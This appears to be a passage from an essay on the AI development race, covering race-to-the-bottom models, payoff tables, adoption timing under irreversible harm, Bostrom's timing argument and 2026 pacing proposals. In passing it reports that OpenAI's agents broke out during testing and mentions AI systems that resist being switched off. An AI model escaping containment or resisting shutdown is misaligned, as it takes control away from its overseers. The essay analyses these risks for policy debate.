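If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread, though, there would be time for repairs, as the race argument's third premise requires, but a lead of a few months would matter little, which removes most of the support for its second. If progress is instead so fast that a few months are decisive, there may be no time for repairs. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a leap sudden enough to give one country a decisive advantage is also the kind most likely to escape that country's control. There could be a middle case,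 in which AI advances quickly enough to matter militarily but slowly enough for developers to keep control of it, but nobody has shown that we are in it.

### Does haste make rivals hastier?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested something close to the fourth premise. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development gave faster progress and higher immediate pay, but it built up a risk to the player, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came partly from players' early habits, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk. A laboratory game with modest stakes is weak evidence of what a government would do. The risk also fell only on the player who took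 it, while a disaster with AI could hit both sides. Still, the result is what one would expect if one side's haste makes the other hurry.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman point out that a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent could attack the leading country's data centres before that happened.

Whether rivals can avoid this depends on what each would do if it trusted the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that a country that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that catastrophe is worth 0 to both countries, mutual restraint is worth 100 to each, winning the race safely is worth 110, and losing it safely is worth 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. One country's expected results are:

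| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 100 | 51 |
| It races | 93.5 | 72 |

A country does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, racing gains 10 points from victory but loses more than that to the risk of catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. If the risk were only 5%, racing against a restrained rival would be worth 104.5 points, and each country would do better to race whatever the other did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which only enforcement would help, not trust alone. With these figures, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk falls below about 9%, so governments that disagree about the danger of AI may also disagree about which dilemma they face.

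Katzke and Futerman think countries could check that others were complying, because a project to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, would look quite different from civilian AI. That is harder to believe now than in 2024, because the companies reporting that AI helps build its successors also sell chatbots, and an inspector could not tell the two activities apart just by looking at a data centre.

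### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety several teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, and then chooses its level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

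Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, e is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader took full precautions, the follower could win by setting s just below 0.8. The follower would do so, because winning that way would be worth almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its precautions until the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader's level is s, overtaking is worth s − 0.2 to the follower and losing is worth 0.5s. These are equal when s is 0.4, so the leader chooses 0.4 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

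In general, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would cut the risk to 20%. Raising e to 1 instead would increase the risk to 80%, even though the teams' capabilities would not change.

The next table gives the average risk of disaster when e is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
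|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, more teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. Surprisingly, the race is also more dangerous when teams have information than when they know nothing. A team that knows nothing accepts a sure loss of safety for a small gain in its chance of winning, while a team that sees a rival just ahead knows how little safety it has to give up to overtake it.

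But the middle row is the worst, because a team that cannot see its rivals has to cut corners in case one of them is close, even when it is far ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found something similar in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). When states learn about each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and compete less, while others find they are close and drastically reduce safety. On balance, public information was less risky than private information, except where a small lead in performance made victory much more likely.

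*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines a race between two states, varying how much each state knows, how severely safety reduces performance, and how hostile the two are. According to the summary of the later version, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will wait until it catches up before using a dangerous technology if the hostility is moderate or the state is not very capable. If the two are bitter enemies, it may not wait. A large lead makes everyone safer in the 2013 model, but this later work suggests that it may not reassure a leading state whose rival is desperate.

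The models also provide the best reason for wanting a lead. Only a developer that is well ahead can be careful without risking its position. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety without giving up the American lead, and he wants to keep export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions instead of racing to extend it.

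None of these models can measure the real risk. In the 2013 model, there is one winner and one chance to get it right, and every team knows how dangerous its own shortcuts are. A team that underestimates the danger would take even fewer precautions. If people could repair a failed system, as they could repair a cracked ship, the outcome would be less grim.

### If the damage cannot be undone

A country without rivals would still have to decide how fast to adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied this decision for a technology that could speed up growth but may prove harmful, and assumed that society can learn about the harm over time. They found that the best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

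A simplified example shows why irreversible damage matters. Suppose a technology would earn $10 billion a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance of being harmful and losing $200 billion because society cannot stop using it. Adopting it at once is worth $70 billion on average, which is a 90% chance of earning $100 billion minus a 10% chance of losing $200 billion. If a year of study would reveal any harm, waiting is worth $81 billion, a 90% chance of earning $90 billion over the remaining nine years. But if society could withdraw the technology after a year and lose only $20 billion, immediate adoption would be worth $88 billion, more than waiting. As in other settings, the option value of waiting depends on whether the delay would reveal the harm and how hard adoption would be to reverse.

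Acemoglu and Lensman also find, more surprisingly, that faster growth makes slower adoption better when the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. In the example, doubling both the earnings and the damage raises the advantage of waiting from $11 billion to $22 billion. AI's great power is therefore not a reason to hurry if it makes mistakes proportionately worse, though enthusiasts often treat it as one. Companies that do not have to pay for all the harm they cause will also adopt the technology faster than is best for society.

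Gans (2024) prefers finding ways to make AI adoption easier to undo. A hospital that keeps its old records system and staff who can use it has some protection if the new one fails. This is good advice for most uses of AI and costs little to follow, but it doesn't help with a system that resists being switched off or a model that thousands of strangers have already copied.

### People who die while others wait

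Delaying more capable AI can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the fullest case for taking such deaths into account. Because 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

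He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If successful AI reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching would therefore increase life expectancy as long as (1 − x) · 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, which means x can be as high as about 97%.

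That figure depends on the benefit being very large and on the alternative being never to launch AI. If AI added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long it would be worth waiting for safer AI. When the initial risk is low, launching as soon as possible is usually best. When it is higher, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. Very slow safety research favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast research does too because a short wait is enough.

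His own death-toll figure gives a break-even test for one more year of delay. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if successful AI would immediately stop all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more existing people than would die because of it if it cut the chance of universal death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, safety researchers would have to remove about a thirteenth of it in that year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is even roughly right, concern for people alive today supports a delay of that length, though not an indefinite one.

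*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and Bostrom says in his own post of the paper that an overall judgement would have to count other important factors. Including people not yet born would justify waiting much longer to reduce the risk of extinction slightly. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration described in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a little unfair, because the paper favours years of delay in many cases, but more people will probably see its headline figure than its tables.

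Bostrom often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This is attractive because researchers learn more from studying a dangerous system than from imagining one. But OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, so a pause just before full deployment might come too late. It would also come when the race was closest and each developer had most to lose by stopping.

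### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (as worded in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the letter, arguing that governments and companies could not build such tools in the middle of an emergency (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It is hard to find a good objection to this, because preparing the tools would take very little time and they would be useful even to someone who expects never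 to need them.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked companies to slow down. At the end of November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, it would also stop developers from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman separately called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

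Until there is a law, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days for each new generation of models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost laughable. He calculates that if AI that no one can control is six generations away, the promise adds up to a delay of 84 days. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. Both totals are too high, since researchers would keep working with older models during each wait. But the comparison suggests that the proposed law might achieve what Amodei wants and that the voluntary promise cannot.

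Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei would reply that a more careless company would then take the lead. The 2013 model can't settle this, because all its teams are equally willing to take risks. A unilateral stop would do the most good if followers depend heavily on the leader's work or if it shocked governments into acting, and the least if another company could take the leader's place within weeks.

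Other critics object to who is proposing the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that would ruin small ones. This is a good reason to apply the rules only to the most capable models, as Amodei mostly proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. His suspicion is reasonable, but it supports having a government regulator with real powers, which Amodei now says he wants too.

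A waiting period would also hold back the leader, because it would apply first to whichever company had the most capable new model, while its competitors caught up. In the race model, a smaller lead means fewer precautions, so the rule could make matters worse unless it also bound the companies behind. The same is true between countries, so Amodei also wants coordination with China and welcomed American steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his plan outside Anthropic. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but by early December Congress had passed no law to slow them down.
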